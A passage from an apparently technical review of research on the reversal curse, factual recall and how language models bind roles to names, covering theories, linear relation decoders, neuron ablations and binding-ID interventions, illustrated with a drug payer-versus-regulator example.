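where L is the loss. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces its own contribution to the loss. The second moves it in the direction meant for b, in proportion to the overlap α·β. If ‖α‖² is 1 and the overlap is 0.3, then a gets 30% of a correction that has nothing to do with it. Similar names are likely to overlap more, so a national health insurance fund and a national health inspectorate might interfere with each other in this way.

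To enforce consistency, Wang and Sun redesigned the model. A "recognition module" turns each name into a vector, and a "semantic module" on top of it predicts the answer's vector instead of the next token. Training moves the prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the right answer and further from its vectors for other entities. An entity therefore has the same kind of vector whether it is in the question or is the answer. The design is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) proposed by Yann LeCun.

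The new model learned to reverse facts, but less well as it got deeper. The table gives its mean reciprocal rank.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Entanglement would have this effect, because the distortions add up from layer to layer. Two other results point to it. Scores fell sharply when more entities shared each part of a name, and they rose when Wang and Sun replaced part of the recognition module with a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own set of weights. A wider ordinary module with nearly the same number of weights helped much less, so size doesn't explain the gain. The memory layer did nothing for an ordinary transformer, which suggests that a model has to solve inconsistency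 before reducing entanglement can help.

The evidence for inconsistency is less direct. Wang and Sun showed that a design which forces an entity's two vectors to match can learn reversal, but that design also changes the training task, and they did not compare the two vectors inside an ordinary model. They acknowledge that the design relies heavily on its designers, who must know where in the network the concepts form. The memory layer also assumes that each name stands for one entity and each entity has one name, but drugs usually have both a brand name and a generic name.

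Ordinary models can sometimes learn the reverse direction even when entities have names. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer next-token models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every "father" and "mother" fact, although the "son" and "daughter" facts implied them. Some models inferred the missing facts almost perfectly, but only with strong enough weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Even then, some runs with different random starts failed.

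The families made the task easier in some ways, because relatives shared a surname, which narrowed the answer to a few people, and each person appeared in several other facts. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to reverse facts about named entities through next-token prediction, without a new architecture.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

According to all of these explanations, learning a fact in one order mostly changes weights that a left-to-right model doesn't use to answer the reverse question. The explanations also fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model can recall A from B only if A was an answer somewhere in training. The identity statements, the masked training and the successful experiments of Wang and Sun and of Kim and colleagues all meet this condition, but meeting it isn't always enough. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model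 from scratch, it reversed facts reliably only if they sometimes hid the second entity as well as the first.

In Ma and colleagues' theory, reversal appears because the most compact set of weights includes it. Weight decay also favours compact weights. When Ma and colleagues increased weight decay in their Llama experiments, accuracy rose from 12% to 55% and then fell. Kim and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern at lower levels of weight decay.

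The explanations make different predictions about whether a model will learn the reverse direction for single-token entities when it has seen many other pairs in both orders. Zhu and colleagues' theorem predicts failure, but Wang and Sun's models succeeded, even with one layer. The predicted failure therefore probably comes more from the theorem's simplifications, such as fixed token vectors, than from left-to-right training in general.

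Only the binding explanation predicts that long or overlapping names make reversal harder. Ma and colleagues did not set out to test this prediction, but their results for names of one, two and three tokens fit it. Only the masked diffusion theory predicts an effect of positional encoding. It also suggests why binding may matter less for masked models. B is visible and A is the answer in both orders, so neither entity has to change roles.

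One-layer results carry over to large models only in part, and the simplest of these models cannot even store some ordinary facts about roles. Suppose X pays for drug 1 and licenses drug 2, while Y licenses drug 1 and pays for drug 2. In Ma and colleagues' model, the entity and the relation each add a fixed amount to an answer's score. Let d₁ and d₂ be the leads over Y that the two drugs give X, and let p and q be the leads that "is paid for by" and "is licensed by" give X. Four correct answers would require

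d₁ + p > 0, d₂ + q > 0, d₁ + q < 0, d₂ + p < 0

The first two conditions imply that d₁ + d₂ + p + q is positive, and the last two imply that it is negative, so no weights can satisfy all four. A theory built on this model can explain why a payer is missing from memory, but it cannot fully explain how a larger model distinguishes payers from regulators.

Large models avoid this limit by combining the entity with the relation before they look up the answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) traced this process in LLaDA and Dream. The first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the position of the visible entity, and the early MLP layers use the combined vector to retrieve the fact. That vector changes with the wording and direction of the question. Retrieval therefore depends on more than the single weight from B to A in the one-layer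 theory, and "who pays for D" and "who covers the cost of D" may not retrieve the same fact equally well.

The masked diffusion paper found the signs its theory predicts in LLaDA and Dream, including correlated attention scores and a rising probability for the reverse answer. This makes its explanation the best tested at a realistic model size. Ma and colleagues' remedy has worked on a pretrained model with one billion weights. Wang and Sun tested their design only on models they trained from scratch on artificial facts.

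## Probing studies of how relations are stored in the weights

Most theories of the reversal curse describe one-layer models that can be solved analytically. A pretrained model has billions of weights, so researchers have to infer how it stores a relation from the vectors it produces. For role confusion, the main question is whether a model stores "who pays for drug D" separately from "who licenses drug D", or stores both as a loose association between the drug and some organisations.

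The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier or formula that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to see whether it can recover a particular piece of information. If it can, the information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it.

### Linear relation decoders

When a transformer reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early and middle layers add facts about Davis to the vector at the last token of his name. About halfway through the network, that vector contains enough information to predict both that he played the trumpet and that he was born in Alton, Illinois. The later layers then pick out the instrument and turn it into the next word.

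Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one matrix could do the work of those later layers. Their linear relation decoder has the form

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the subject's vector at a chosen middle layer and o is the final vector, from which the model reads off the next word. The matrix W and the offset b belong to the relation, so the same pair should turn Miles Davis into "trumpet" and Cat Stevens into "guitar".

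They calculated W and b from the model itself instead of training them. Let F be the model's actual computation from s to o, and let s₀ be the vector of one example subject. W is then the Jacobian of F at s₀, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The offset is

b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

This replaces F with a straight-line approximation near s₀, like a tangent to a curve. They averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation. The averaged W understated how strongly the output responds to the subject, so they multiplied it by a constant greater than 1, using the same constant for every relation in a given model.

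Hernandez and colleagues measured how well a decoder works by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same next token as the full model. This compares the decoder with the model, not with the truth, although they tested only facts that the model got right. They checked only the first token of each answer.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. For almost half of them, a linear decoder matched the model's own prediction more than 60% of the time. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive, where no linear method tested scored above 6%, even though GPT-J could name the heads of 69 companies. The worst results tended to come from relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible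 answers for one layer to encode linearly. Payers and regulators are organisations too, so linear decoders might also fail for them.

A decoder could match the model's answers without resembling what the model does. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the decoder backwards. If o is the vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", the change to the subject's vector that should switch the answer is

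Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue as usual. (In practice, they used an approximate inverse of W that leaves out its weakest directions.) With the settings that made these changes most effective, the success rate had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness across relations. For the relations with good decoders, this is fairly strong evidence that the model does something close to the linear calculation.

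A decoder can also find an answer that the model fails to give. In one test, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence a third time for GPT-J to complete. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time, while a decoder applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time. A similar check could help diagnose a borrowed answer. If a model names agency A as the payer for drug D, but a payer decoder applied to D's vector gives the correct payer, insurer I, then the model has stored the payer and goes wrong at a later step. This check would require a reliable payer decoder, which no one appears to have published.

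### Decoders that work for other relations

If a model stores two relations separately, the decoder for one should not work for the other. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They defined "faithfulness" as agreement with the true answer, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

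They began with the same 47 relations, which mostly have little to do with each other. Most decoders did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. Some of these matches were superficial. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the basic adjective.

They then built a set of 79 relations, many of which overlap in meaning. Three of these link personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations to the gender that people stereotypically associate with them. The decoder for any of these three relations scored about 0.65 on the other two, and the occupation decoder scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did. The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though they scored only about 0.3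 on either relation.

Larger groups of decoders formed around countries and antonyms. The country group included decoders that map a landmark to its country and a language to the country where people mainly speak it. The decoders in another group, including those that map a chip to its manufacturer and a theorem to the mathematician it is named after, did little more than copy their input.

Christ and colleagues conclude that linear decoders are "property extractors", which read a coarse property such as "country" or "gender" from whatever subject they receive and don't represent a specific relation such as "is located in".

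The country group supports this better than the gender group. The gender relations have only two possible answers, so a decoder that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5, and 0.65 is not far above that. Decoders for relations on the same topic also did not always work for each other. Those for age relations, such as the name for a young animal and the age at which a famous person died, did not. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of people such as actors and athletes.

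The decoders are also highly compressible. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network, a compact replacement that generates all the matrices from shared parts. With fewer than a million numbers, it predicted answers more accurately than decoders calculated by the original method, whose accuracy averaged 0.41. They attribute the compression partly to properties that relations share. But the 47 relations overlap little and their decoders still compressed well, so some of the compression must come from another kind of regularity.

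They also tested whether the network could produce decoders for relations it had not seen in training. It succeeded only when a new relation was so close to one from training that their decoders were already interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6", the network produced decoders for new additions and subtractions that averaged 96% accuracy. Ordinary relations evidently don't form such a regular series, at least in a sample of 79.

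Relations can share a decoder without causing errors when each subject has only one answer of the relevant kind. A landmark is in one country and a dish comes from one country, so a general "country" decoder can work for both relations. The same decoder would make errors on a company incorporated in one country and headquartered in another, because it would give the same answer to both questions.

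Payers and regulators could be a case of this second kind, but this is a conjecture, since none of the 79 relations is about paying or regulating and no one has tested the pair. If the decoders for "is paid for by" and "is licensed by" both extract something like "organisation responsible for this drug", both would return the same name for D, perhaps the organisation that training texts most often link with it. The model might still answer correctly by a nonlinear route, as GPT-J does for chief executives. To test the conjecture, researchers could take drugs whose payer and regulator a model names correctly, apply the payer decoder, and count how often it returns the regulator.

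The evidence comes from GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX, which have 6, 8 and 20 billion weights. All three showed the same grouping of relations. Christ and colleagues leave open whether this grouping extends to larger models or to those trained to follow instructions. Their method captures only the part of a model's computation that a linear formula can approximate.

### Linear relations and invented answers

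A general-purpose decoder will produce an answer for any subject, even one the model has stored no facts about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suspected that this makes some relations more prone to invented answers than others. They created 200 fictitious subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models of seven or eight billion weights about them, for example which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The right response is that the answer is unknown, so they counted any specific answer, such as "United States", as a hallucination.

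To measure how linear each relation is, they fitted W and b to three quarters of a set of real facts and tested them on the rest. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

linearity = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The score is high if the decoder moves the subject's vector much closer to the direction of the right answer. The score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the head of a company.

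Across the 15 relations, linearity correlated with the rate of invented answers in all four models, with coefficients from 0.58 to 0.84. In two larger Mistral models, the coefficients were 0.90 at 24 billion weights and 0.58 at 123 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can easily produce a country for an unfamiliar building because that relation is more linear, but is more likely to refuse when a relation is less linear because an answer is harder to produce.

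The number of possible answers could explain part of this. There are only a few continents, so a guess about a landmark's continent always sounds reasonable, whereas a guess about a company's chief executive has to name a person. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict hallucination after allowing for simple measures of how concentrated the answers were, but say they could not fully separate the two explanations. Each correlation also rests on only 15 relations, and they did not change anything inside the models to test the cause.

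With real subjects, linearity predicted the kind of mistake a model made. The four models gave 13,960 answers that differed from the answer key, and 81% of these were at least plausible, such as a real but incorrect country. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For less linear relations, models more often invented someone. For example, one model gave the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin as "Salomon Menuhin", who did not exist. Another language model with web search rated the answers' plausibility and agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample of 120.

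One of the relations linked a product to the company that developed it. Its linearity was 0.92, so a relation can be highly linear even when its answers are organisations. If "is paid for by" behaves similarly, a model with no training data about a drug may readily name a real insurer for it. That error would come from missing knowledge rather than role confusion, but in either case a user would see a plausible but wrong payer.

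### Neurons tied to one relation

A decoder summarises what many layers do together, but it doesn't identify the parts involved. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that respond to a relation regardless of its subject. They define a neuron as one output of a weight matrix in an MLP layer. They studied the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama-2, the smaller of which has about 836,000 such neurons.

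For each of 12 relations, researchers in one study collected prompts that the model answered correctly and mixed them with four times as many prompts about other relations. They ranked the neurons by how well each one's output separated the two groups and kept the top 3,000. They then set these neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 further facts with different subjects.

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. The number that had to be switched off to lower accuracy varied greatly between relations. Switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but switching off 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%.

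All the prompts for a relation used similar wording, so a neuron could score well by detecting certain words. Liu and colleagues therefore translated the test questions into five languages. The neurons found with English prompts also affected most relations in the other languages, which suggests they respond to more than the English wording.

The neurons for "mother" and "father" overlapped most, with 2,053 of the 3,000 in common. Two random sets of that size would share about 11. Switching off the "father" neurons also lowered accuracy on mothers. But the two relations were tested largely on the same people, so some of the shared neurons may respond to those people rather than to parenthood. Other pairs shared almost no subjects and overlapped much less, although "occupation" and "position in a sport" still had 297 neurons in common.

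Much of the remaining overlap seems to come from the types of entity involved. Liu and colleagues also identified neurons for concepts such as "company" and "city", and found that relations tended to share neurons with the concepts they connect. For example, the relation between a company and its chief executive shared neurons with "company". The relations between a drug and its payer and between a drug and its regulator have the same types of subject and answer, so their neurons would probably overlap too.

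Two relations can share neurons without depending on each other. The relations for a company's chief executive and its headquarters shared many neurons, yet switching off the neurons for the chief executive slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about mothers rose when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. They suggest that some neurons confuse the model when it handles a different relation. This would fit role confusion, since a neuron that helps the model find regulators could push it towards a regulator when the question is about payers.

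The evidence for this interference is weak. With 50 test facts per relation, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so a slight improvement may come from only one or two facts. The pattern also differed between the two models. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the 7B model but made them worse in the 13B model.

Rare facts may be more vulnerable than common ones to the loss of neurons. Llama-2's training data is not public, so Liu and colleagues used a large open collection of text to count how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together. For most relations, the facts that the model could still recall after losing 3,000 neurons were more frequent than those it could not. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

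### Adding up clues from the subject and the question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall facts by adding up partial evidence from several components, each of which may be unable to produce the answer by itself. They studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. This process is less selective than a direct lookup of a drug's payer, which should not bring up the regulator.

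The paper's toy example is a program that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by combining two parts, neither of which tests for that directly. One part adds 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, the other adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and the program always subtracts 1.5. A positive total means the number is divisible by 6. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 8, which is divisible by 2 but not by 3.

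To see what each component of the language model adds, Chughtai and colleagues converted its output into scores for the possible next words. Four kinds of component raised the score of the right answer:

- Subject heads are attention heads that read from the subject and supply its attributes, whatever the question. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".
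- Relation heads read from the words that state the relation and supply many typical answers. For "is in the country of", they raise Italy, Spain and other countries, with little regard for the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both places and favour the correct answer over other typical ones.
- MLP layers at the end of the prompt raise many typical answers to the relation.

When a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, Italy scores highest because its score is raised once for being connected with the Colosseum and again for being a country. Rome gets only the first increase, and Spain gets only the second.

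This method works well when only one candidate fits both the subject and the question. But agency A and insurer I both fit, because both are connected with drug D and both are organisations that might pay for health care. The scores below are invented to show how A, the regulator, could rank first. J is an insurer with no connection to D, and T is the test that patients must pass.

| Candidate | From "D" | From "who pays for" | Total | From "who licenses" | Total |
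| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Insurer I | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Insurer J | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Test T | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model answers A, the agency, to both questions. This is right for the licence but wrong for the payment, where A is a borrowed answer. The words "who pays for" favour the insurer, I, by 3 points to 2, but the agency's closer association with the drug outweighs this, so A wins by 7 points to 6. Models exponentiate such scores to get probabilities, so a 1-point lead makes A about 2.7 times as likely as I. If the question had given A no points, the insurer would have won by 6 to 5.

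The table doesn't include the mixed heads, which could correct the error by favouring I only when the question is about payment. A real model must have some such mechanism, because fixed scores alone can't store every combination of roles, as in Ma and colleagues' one-layer model.

Chughtai and colleagues also think their results partly explain the reversal curse, because the components that recall B from A work in only one direction.

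The evidence for the additive account comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, including only those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. A brief check of other models found similar mechanisms, but there were signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which would make the simple division of labour between components less accurate.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same output from a given attention head. Whatever those inputs have in common is what the head's output encodes. They examined 25 heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. For a soccer-related subject, one head's output encoded "soccer" and stayed almost the same when the question was about the language the subject speaks. For the economist Joseph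 Schumpeter, one head supplied his profession and another his nationality or language. None of the heads reliably selected the attribute that the question asked for. Huang and colleagues warn that heads they did not examine may do so, and that other models may work differently.

### Keeping every answer in the subject's vector

A model could also store all the facts about a subject in the subject's vector and then select one, instead of adding up clues. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how a one-layer transformer could do this. They give each possible answer a code of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector contains one block for each relation, and each block holds the code of the right answer.

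Suppose that I has the code (1, −1, 1) and A has the code (−1, 1, 1). With payers in the first block and regulators in the second, the vector for D is

(1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 1)

The question determines a number f for each block, which is 0 for the relation asked about and at least 2 for the others. The MLP then replaces every entry v with

max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

If f is 0, this leaves v unchanged. If f is 2 or more, both terms are 0, so the block becomes 0. A question about the payer therefore keeps (1, −1, 1), the code for I, and erases the code for A. The MLP stores only the procedure for selecting a block, not facts about drugs or insurers. Unlike a plain sum of clues, this design can store any combination of payers and regulators.

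For N entities and R relations, the construction needs vectors of length

6R log₂N + 1

The length grows slowly with the number of entities, because each doubling adds 6R. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, it is 1,153. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models on sets of random facts of this size, and 128 dimensions were enough. When they kept the entities' vectors at their random starting values, so that the models could not store answers there, the models needed 512 dimensions.

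They then checked whether the trained MLP works as a selector. They froze it, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated the subject vectors that would encode those facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, which an MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done.

The theory also predicts that when the vectors are too short, the blocks have to share dimensions, so the selector cannot isolate one answer and returns a mixture of several. The table shows how often a wrong answer was the right subject's answer to a different relation. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of errors.

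| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Questions answered correctly | Errors that gave another relation's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Random, fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Random, fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% |

These errors are borrowed answers, and this result is the most direct demonstration so far of how a model's way of storing facts can produce them. They made up about a third of all the model's responses at 48 dimensions. The model still retained the correct answer in these cases. On average, it assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other answers combined. When it was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

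The comparison with fixed vectors shows that how a model stores facts affects which errors it makes. At similar accuracy, models that could not store answers in the subject's vector mistakenly gave answers from other relations at most about half as often as models that could.

In these experiments, any entity could be the answer to any relation, so the type of answer never helped the model choose. This is fairly close to the case of payers and regulators, but unlike most pairs of relations, such as birthplace and occupation, whose answers differ in type. Real models have vectors with thousands of dimensions, but those vectors also have to hold far more than 16 relations. It is unknown whether crowding causes wrong answers in real models, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave that test to future work.

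Researchers tested whether real language models store answers in the subject's vector. For 42 relations, they trained linear probes to predict the answer from the vector at the subject's last token, then tested them on subjects not used in training. The five models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The best layer was usually well past the middle of the network.

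Part of this success may come from the names. Probes on the first vectors, before the model has processed the name, already reached 0.44 for people. A name is often a clue to someone's gender, language or country, so a probe can guess these without the model having stored any fact about that person. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore better evidence of stored facts than the final score.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, had compiled the facts for this test, so the researchers repeated it with T-REx, a dataset based on Wikipedia. They included only facts that each model knew. In the three models, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

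The probes confirm that later layers could extract many answers from the subject's vector with a simple calculation, but not that a pretrained model selects among those answers as the toy models do. The theory also assumes that the answers to different relations are unrelated, so each relation gets its own block. In real data, many relations have similar answers, and Ravfogel and colleagues expect the best arrangement of vectors to reflect this. Blocks that overlap for similar relations would be consistent with the interchangeable decoders that Christ and colleagues found, and would also make a payer and a regulator harder to separate.

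## Probing studies of how roles are attached to names in a text

When a prompt says that insurer I pays for drug D and agency A licenses it, the model has to keep track of which organisation does what, even though it doesn't have to recall either fact from training. It does this using the vectors it computes as it reads. Some researchers have looked for roles in these vectors, and others have changed the vectors to see whether the model's answer changes.

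### Roles in a model's sentence vectors

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues tested whether training on word prediction alone teaches a model to represent roles. In "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, who acts, and the author is the patient, who is acted upon. The researchers studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest of which has eight billion weights.

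The researchers tested 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". For each, they took one vector that can reflect the whole sentence, usually the one at the final full stop, and compared it with the vectors for two rewordings. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but changes the grammar, while "the author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. In all four models, the vector for the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original's. About 120 people who rated the similarity of such pairs considered the passive sentence closer.

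This kind of comparison shows which differences dominate a vector, but a small part of the vector might still represent roles. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same roles or swapped ones. The 1,200 sentences had 12 grammatical structures, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and the classifiers were tested on structures left out of training. Most scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures in the test.

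Attention heads gave better results. The analysis required heads that attend to both earlier and later words, so it covered only BERT. The best head reached 79%, and in most structures it attended more strongly from the verb to the agent than to the patient. For comparison, 70% of the human volunteers rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with swapped roles, though their task wasn't quite the same.

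The vector at the full stop contains more than the linear classifiers found. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct a sentence from that vector alone. It perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker" using vectors from any of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

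These sentences all had the same active form, so word order was enough to determine the roles. When the grammar varied, McCoy and colleagues approximated the vectors better by encoding each word's position in the sentence than by encoding its grammatical role. The full-stop vector therefore seems to encode mainly word order, from which a later step could compute who did what.

### Readable and used information

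Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information, and the probe may have learned part of the task itself. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, checked for the second problem by fitting the same kind of probe to untrained networks. The probes had to find the words that answered questions such as "Who took a walk?". For their largest model, with 57 million weights, the probe's F1 was 44.7 after pretraining and 26.1 with random weights, so only about 19 points can be attributed to pretraining.

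Griffiths and Musolesi then switched off neurons that responded selectively to agents, fine-tuned the models and tested them on questions about agents. F1 fell from 2.9 to 0 in the smallest model but rose from 9.6 to 24.0 in the largest, where these neurons had apparently been hurting performance. These figures come from single training runs with very low scores, and the models could have compensated for the lost neurons during fine-tuning. But the effect of switching off the neurons also changed with model size in GPT-2 and Pythia, on which Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test five times.

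Copying could explain why readable information sometimes has little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

new vector = t + Au

Suppose a layer forms a token's new vector by adding its current vector to the previous token's vector multiplied by a matrix A. If the direction v represents "payer", the new vector can contain v from the current token and Av from the previous one. A probe could read the role from Av even if later layers use only v, and changing Av would then leave the answer unchanged. The best direction for predicting a model's behaviour can therefore differ from the best direction for controlling it. The fitting method also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail under intervention.

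To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may still be using another copy of the information.

### Role reversal and the next verb

A model can also identify the participants correctly and make little use of this when it predicts the next word. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served". The verb is much less plausible in the second phrase, although the words are the same. They measured how much less a model expected it:

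effect = log₂ P(served | plausible context) − log₂ P(served | reversed context)

The reversal had almost no effect on the smallest GPT-2 model. It did affect larger GPT-2 models, BERT and RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), but replacing one of the nouns with an unsuitable one affected them more.

Even the smallest GPT-2 model had an attention head that seemed to find the right subject. At the verb, this head gave 53% of its attention to the subject and 18% or 19% to the object, whether or not the roles were reversed. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models probably identify the roles but use them poorly when judging which verb fits.

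The evidence for correct identification is weaker than it looks. The study chose this head because it attended most to the subject, but in these phrases the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb. A head that attended to the nearest noun, regardless of role, would give much the same result. The study also did not test whether altering the head changed the prediction.

Human readers also make little immediate use of roles. The N400 is an electrical brain response that is larger when a word is less expected. In the studies Lee and colleagues drew on, the N400 for "served" was similar in both versions but changed when a noun was replaced. People work out the roles a little later, which fits with the ratings Denning and colleagues collected from volunteers who had time to think.

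Models no longer resemble readers when the form of the verb changes. Readers again showed no early difference between "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring", but this contrast produced the largest effect in every model. Probes also separated the two versions almost perfectly, though they could have relied on the different verb endings rather than on information about who was eating.

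Lee and colleagues tested only small, older models, and the larger of these generally did better. More recent models still have some trouble labelling roles when asked directly. *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025) found that language models did worse than human annotators in tests that included GPT-4o.

### Shared markers

Interventions have revealed more about how a model keeps several pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. They proposed that a model adds a matching marker, which they call a binding ID, to the two members of each pair:

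vector for the kth person = name + person marker k

vector for the kth country = country + country marker k

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. "How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" proposes that a model attaches matching markers to each person and their country, and answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose marker matches his. To test this, the researchers averaged over many texts to estimate how the second country's marker differs from the first's. They added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should swap the markers without changing which country each vector represents. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer stated in the text.

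| Change to the vectors | First person | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' markers swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's markers swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, both swapped | 97% | 100% |

Swapping either set of markers alone made the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, so the edits had not simply damaged the vectors. This is strong evidence that the model uses the markers.

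The markers are not specific to countries. Feng and Steinhardt took marker differences from a task about coloured shapes and applied them to texts with three people and three countries. The model got 71% right, compared with 88% using differences from the countries task itself and 33% for guessing. The swaps also worked better in larger models. But the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, and it could barely tell the pairs apart when two markers were very similar. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how later work used the shared markers to read whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy", from a model's vectors.

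All of these texts used one relation at a time, so the marker on a person was enough to find the answer. If a text says that one party pays for a drug and another licenses it, the drug belongs to two pairs. To answer "who pays for the drug?", the model must also use the verb, and these experiments don't show how it does that.

### Order of mention

The markers may record little more than the order in which the pairs appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models texts that stated what was in each of seven boxes. One text began with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors for the boxes lay along one main direction in the order the boxes appeared in the text, regardless of their letters.

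Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction before the model completed "Box Z contains the":

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

In this formula, x is the original vector, B projects it into the small space that contains the order code, and Bᵀ converts the result back. The size of a step is v, the number of steps is β, and α sets the strength of the edit. After one step, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". A third step should have led to the fourth object, a coat, but the answer was still "map". Steps four to six gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. According to Dai and colleagues, such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step may not always reach the next range.

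The text still said that the coffee was in Box Z, so changing the order code was enough to override a stated fact. This seems to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt, who found almost no effect when they moved the position codes of the names and countries within the text. Both results make sense if the model numbers the pairs as it reads and later relies on those numbers rather than on where the words are.

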